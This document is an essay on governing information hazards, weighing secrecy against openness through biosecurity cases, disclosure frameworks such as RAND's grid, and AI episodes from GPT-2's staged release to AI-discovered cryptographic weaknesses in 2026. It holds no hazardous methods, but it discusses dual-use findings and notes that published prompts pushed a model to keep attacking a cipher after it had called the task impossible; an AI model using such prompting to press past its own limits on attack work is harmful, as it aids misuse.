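Secrecy also benefits the people who control it. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's 1989 essay "The Weapon of Openness", which argues that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them, so it's unsurprising that they see publication as a threat to security. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a forum post, sets out the rest of his case. Secret projects can't easily call on outside experts, so they tend to settle technical disputes by politics, and waste goes unnoticed. Secrecy can work well for a short time, as in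 the Manhattan Project, while people keep the habits they learned in the open, but the damage accumulates after that.

The post also notes that Kantrowitz gives few examples and fewer sources, and that private companies routinely develop products in secret without becoming dysfunctional. A commenter says the US National Security Agency probably discovered an important code-breaking technique years before it was openly published, and sees no sign that long-lived secret organisations steadily get worse. The claim of inevitable decay is therefore weak. The point about insiders' incentives is stronger, and is a good reason to have someone with nothing to gain from secrecy review a decision to withhold information.

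The harm most relevant to the guide's readers is to shared inquiry. Crawford and colleagues complain that "Info hazard!" can end a discussion without explanation, because the reasons might be hazardous too. People may then take the subject to less careful forums, or start dangerous work because nobody warned them. Talking can prevent this. In 1972 a graduate student mentioned that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist heard of the plan and reminded her supervisor, Paul Berg, that the virus could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells, a danger the laboratory hadn't fully thought through.

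*Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes similar trouble among effective altruists who work on biological risks. Junior people defer to senior ones without learning their reasons, and fixate on a few approved projects. Advocates then struggle to justify their proposals to outsiders without describing the threat. Stockpiling powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, for instance, would cost about $40 billion, and the respirators would last only around five years.

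In the guide's defence, most of its list falls well short of secrecy. Thinking longer, reframing, building defences and improving institutions don't require anyone to hide a finding, and delay or limited sharing can be temporary. Only two of the responses, refraining and discouraging others, are meant to keep information out of the world altogether. Bostrom makes the same distinction when he says that mitigation needn't mean bans or censorship, and can simply mean investing less in finding certain things out.

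The reply works against Kantrowitz, who was mainly attacking secret government programmes. It works less well against the complaint about biosecurity, because sharing with a trusted few is enough to create insiders, and one of the eleven responses is to steer people away from a concept without saying why. The biosecurity post proposes a written manual on what is hazardous, a hotline for people who are unsure, and a moderated private forum. The hotline would help the biology student most, since someone who has just found a weakness in the health system may not know three people who reason well about terrorism.

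## What biologists and AI developers have done with risky findings

In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, a poison that regularly appears on official lists of potential weapons. Its genetic sequence seemed to differ substantially from those of the seven known types, A to G, and the antitoxins for those types didn't seem to neutralize it. The researchers asked to publish without depositing the sequence in a public database, since having it would make the toxin easier to obtain. The journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin for it.

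Aird and Shovelain's test did not yet exist, but it would have marked the sequence as potent and rare, and their list of responses includes sharing only part of a finding as a middle option. The researchers withheld the sequence because they believed no antitoxin existed. The result was still poor because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, this severely restricted the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received and tested strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted both of the original findings: the toxin appeared to be a hybrid of types A and F, and the existing antitoxin for type A neutralized it. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that this antitoxin worked.

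The guide offers little protection against this mistake, because the estimate of potency comes from whoever made the discovery. The third response, thinking harder about the risks, wouldn't have helped much either, because the researchers needed an experiment by a second laboratory. Giving the sequence to a few trusted laboratories at the start might have settled the matter sooner. Lewis and colleagues judge that the worst case was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, so at least limited disclosure may have been better. The microbiologist Paul Keim, commenting on the later tests, warned that it is unethical to hold back rival researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons.

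### Mousepox, bird flu and three principles

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Readers feared that someone could modify smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. The Australian government thought publication was safer, since another group might otherwise create something dangerous without realising it. Some scientists replied that the result was predictable and nobody should have done the work, but the paper prompted research on drugs against smallpox.

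Ten years later, Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka separately showed that H5N1 bird flu could become contagious between mammals. A US government advisory board recommended against publishing their papers, though Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta. A moratorium on such research followed, and both papers were eventually published. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument largely unresolved, because knowing the mutations might help an attacker but would also help health officials decide which wild strains to watch.

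They offer three principles. Scientists should anticipate hazards before doing the work, weigh how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. The guide also recommends checking for hazards before a project starts. The flu dispute shows the risk of waiting, because by the time the board objected, the public argument was itself drawing attention to the experiments that experts feared. Like Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the second principle takes defenders into account. Under the third, scientists might verify who is reading or avoid spelling out a misuse that specialists could infer.

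### Guidance for newcomers

Few people will ever hold a finding like Fouchier's, but many will join a reading group where somebody starts speculating about plagues. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, address those people. They advise them to

- avoid brainstorming new ways to cause harm with biology,
- use well-known historical examples of threats where possible,
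- concentrate on defences that work against many threats,
- consult others before acting,
- intervene kindly when a discussion drifts towards hazards, and
- ask for help.

They also list topics that seem safe to discuss, including the mousepox and bird flu papers.

Bakerlee and Alexanian argue for silence because it delays the spread of dangerous knowledge. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years anyway. Publicising it today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, raising the risk from that design by half. They say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but the increase is actually 2.5% of the total. If the 30-year risk of catastrophe was 10%, early disclosure would raise it to 10.25%, an increase of only 0.25 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed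 100 million people, that increase would still mean 250,000 expected deaths.

Keeping a finding secret can be worthwhile even if the secret doesn't last forever, which is easy to forget when applying the guide's idea of rarity. Researchers may also expect others to catch up sooner than they do. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did.

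They concede that their norms are "awful" for how a field reasons. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, the forum post that complained of deference in biosecurity, reports that a sympathetic professor couldn't understand how these researchers expected to solve a problem without discussing its nature. Alexanian replied that the guidance has critics on several sides. Some want explicit policies instead of tactful interventions. Others think so much caution draws attention to the existence of dangerous ideas, and others think it encourages secrecy and deference.

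Two other replies are more practical. A grantmaker wrote that much of the field's opacity has nothing to do with hazards, because writing things up takes time and funders worry about donors and public relations. Those obstacles are easier to remove. Another commenter recommended giving policymakers the least hazardous justification for each proposal. For example, the risk of natural pandemics is reason enough to stockpile basic protective equipment, so nobody needs to describe an engineered one. This is the guide's fourth response, reframing, and it seems to have very little downside.

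Senior people also disagree. For *Anonymous answers*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed biosecurity experts and published eleven of their views on managing information hazards. About four argue fairly directly for more openness. One complains that governments share only some of the sequences they believe to be dangerous with the people who screen DNA orders, as if the screeners were untrusted outsiders. Another says that a small number of people have used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal of influence, and that they are wrong too often on subjects outsiders can check to justify such trust. By contrast, an expert who worries about attention hazards would disclose information publicly only when there is no other way to reach the intended audience.

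The eleven people 80,000 Hours chose for their standing aren't a representative sample, and several hold intermediate views, but their disagreement shows that experience alone doesn't settle how cautious to be. A newcomer who follows the guide's advice to consult someone could get opposite answers from two well-qualified people.

### Procedures for sharing and withholding

Some biologists have tried to replace case-by-case judgement with rules. Piers Millett, one of Lewis's co-authors, considers people who find a flaw in the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, says they should not

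1. publicly release it without a fix,
2. set an impossible deadline for fixing it,
3. refuse to report it without a reward,
4. test it on a screening tool without the operator's consent, or
5. turn it into an actual biological hazard.

Several of these are ordinary practice in computer security, where the US cybersecurity agency may disclose a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even if it hasn't been fixed. The threat of publication pushes slow companies to fix flaws sooner. Millett objects that a biological weakness may take much longer to fix, or may have no fix, in which case attackers would only learn from the deadline when to expect the details. He finds it much harder to say what people should do, and calls for a reporting system that doesn't yet exist.

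Restricted access is a promising option for information that legitimate researchers need but shouldn't post online. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how a 2025 paper in *Science* on DNA-synthesis screening uses it. Researchers who want the withheld data or code apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is tiered by hazard, and successful applicants sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. An endowment pays for the scheme, which has provisions for declassifying material once the risk subsides and for another organisation to take over.

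This is the guide's sixth response, sharing with selected people, but it doesn't depend on whom the discoverer knows. It would have suited the botulinum sequence well. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello to similarly control access to biological AI tools according to each tool's risk. A follow-up post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), addresses the worry about delays by considering how such controls on data would have worked in the first days of the pandemic.

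The guide doesn't match responses to hazards, but RAND, an American research organisation, has tried to do so, at least for its own biosecurity work. Its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure covering a project from proposal to publication.

The lead researcher first fills in a short form alongside the proposal, usually in less than half an hour. If the project is unlikely to create a hazard, the researcher says so and skips the remaining questions. Otherwise the form covers who might misuse the information, how much harm they could do, what could reduce the risk, and what benefits the world would lose without the research. Managers then approve the project, change it or stop it. Within eight weeks of the start, and before the halfway point, the team completes a longer form. The team repeats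 both forms at the end of the project, before publishing, to catch anything unexpected.

The longer form produces scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequences. The team averages and adjusts them, then looks up the result in a grid with four risk groups.

| Risk group | RAND's recommendation | Nearest response in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Proceed as normal | 1. Develop or share it |
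| Intermediate | Publish without hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data | 5. Share only part |
| High | Do the research, but share results only with people who need them | 6. Share with some people |
| Critical | Don't do the research | 7. Avoid developing it |

The grid is least reliable for the risks that worry Aird and Shovelain most. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that it can give the same likelihood score to a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. For an outbreak that would kill a million people, that is the difference between 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. They recommend direct calculation for unlikely but severe events, which again requires the kind of judgement the grid was meant to replace.

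RAND's managers can also consult a review board of internal and external experts, but they keep the final decision. This is better than leaving the decision to the discoverer, though an organisation that depends on publishing research isn't a neutral judge of when to publish. The repeated check is probably the part most worth copying. A researcher working alone could run the guide's test at the start, middle and end of a project, which would take about an afternoon in total.

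### From GPT-2 to broken cryptography

AI developers first faced the question prominently in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it held back the full model and released increasingly large versions over nine months. This staged release was a form of the guide's second response. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, trained and released their own copy. They argued that others could do the same, and that large language models were the best way to counter machine-written text. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

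Access to GPT-2 had been limited for about six months when Gokaslan and Cohen built their own version. They didn't need OpenAI's files, only the published method and enough computing power. OpenAI's caution was still reasonable, because nobody could be sure in 2019 that GPT-2 was as harmless as it now looks, and waiting nine months had few downsides.

Two decisions in 2026 involved much more serious findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. An AI model working with one researcher took about 60 hours to find the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Anthropic told HAWK's designers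 in June, gave advance copies to government and industry, and then published the full method with demonstration code.

Publishing the flaw put no one at risk because HAWK was not in use, and the competition was meant to find such flaws before deployment. Anthropic added that researchers should consider what to do if a model broke something already in use.

By December that had happened. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards. Both companies said they will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

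| | HAWK, July 2026 | Internet cryptography, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In use? | No | Yes |
| Who heard first | HAWK's designers | The US government |
| What became public | The algorithm, method and code | That weaknesses exist, and that newer standards escape them |
| Remedy | Larger keys or a different scheme | Moving to the newer standards |
| Guide's responses | 2 and 6, then 1 | 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 |

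Both companies are applying the ninth response, making discovery by others less likely, by strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The guide's distinction between information and implementation fits this combination well, because secrecy gives people time to replace the cryptography, which removes the danger.

### Was the announcement itself a hazard?

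An announcement can still do harm when it withholds the method. From the December statement, anyone with a strong AI model could learn that the mathematics of widely used cryptography is worth attacking, that two companies had succeeded, and which standards weren't worth attacking. By Bostrom's definition, this is an attention hazard and partly an idea hazard.

It probably added less than it might have, because the HAWK paper had already shown what models could do. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) also recounts rumours that AI companies were withholding such discoveries. By 29 November there was so much speculation that cryptographers had formed a group to assess claimed advances, as *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported. The group's 21 members will also advise on responsible disclosure, according to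 CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*.

The better argument for the announcement is that a warning without details is useful to defenders but mostly useless to attackers. Replacement standards already exist, so a bank can switch to them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, while an attacker still has to find the method. The botulinum researchers had no such option, because nobody can make an antitoxin knowing only that a toxin exists. Staying silent would also have been risky. When two companies make similar discoveries within months of each other, a third group will probably do so before long, and everyone else would still have been moving to the new standards on the old timetable.

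The vagueness also caused problems. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) describes how the US government issued a warning on 2 December without naming the affected cryptography, while the experts who could have explained it stayed quiet. He thinks panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades, and wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. But Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. She also notes that a mathematical advance isn't necessarily a practical break, a distinction missing from the rumours.

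Soghoian's proposal seems better, provided the briefings go to a small group. Outsiders could examine the evidence and say how serious the problem is, as they did when they finally corrected the botulinum claim. The companies wouldn't have to publish a method while banks and hospitals still depend on the weak algorithms. Even after the banks and hospitals switch, caution may be reasonable for a while, since attackers could have stored old encrypted messages.

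According to Soghoian, the US National Security Agency has already imposed a shutdown of the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for resuming it. He considers this unwise and unlikely to work. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's similar view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Given how quickly two companies made them, that is a strong objection to a long ban, but a weaker one to a pause of a few months, which would at least limit how many people have a working attack before the replacements are in place.

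### Research meant to make AI safer

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for years about findings that could also make those systems more powerful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a way to train AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly as safety research. The method became central to chatbots such as ChatGPT, and critics blamed it for speeding up the industry. Christiano replied in 2023 that its safety benefits outweighed that effect, partly because developers would have found other ways to make the models useful. In the guide's terms, he argued that the technique was potent but not very rare.

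The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, took the opposite course in 2018 and stopped publishing most new results by default. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a middle course in a 2023 post about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They would publish work widely if it had little potential to improve capabilities, and share the rest with a few trusted people first. This is a sensible use of the guide's list, but it requires guessing what other developers will do with an insight.

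Testing models for dangerous abilities raises the same problem. Along with the attack on HAWK, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. It included the model's recorded reasoning and the prompts that got the model to keep trying after it had responded that the task was impossible. Anthropic also helped academics build a public benchmark for such abilities. These publications show cryptographers what attacks to expect, but they also give other developers a score to improve and hints on how to improve it. By December, Anthropic was withholding its methods.

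Bakerlee and Alexanian thought the published biology tests they knew of in early 2024 were fairly responsible, because the testers measured whether models made known routes to harm easier and didn't look for new ones. By that standard, the HAWK researchers' work was riskier, because they were looking for new attacks. Full publication was easy to defend only because nobody used HAWK.

Restricted access is harder to arrange for alignment research than for biology. A committee can turn away an applicant who has no good reason to see data on DNA screening. But the AI companies that most need a better safety technique are also the ones best able to use it to build stronger systems. Sharing the technique only with them may be worth doing because it keeps it from less careful developers, though it doesn't slow the leading companies.
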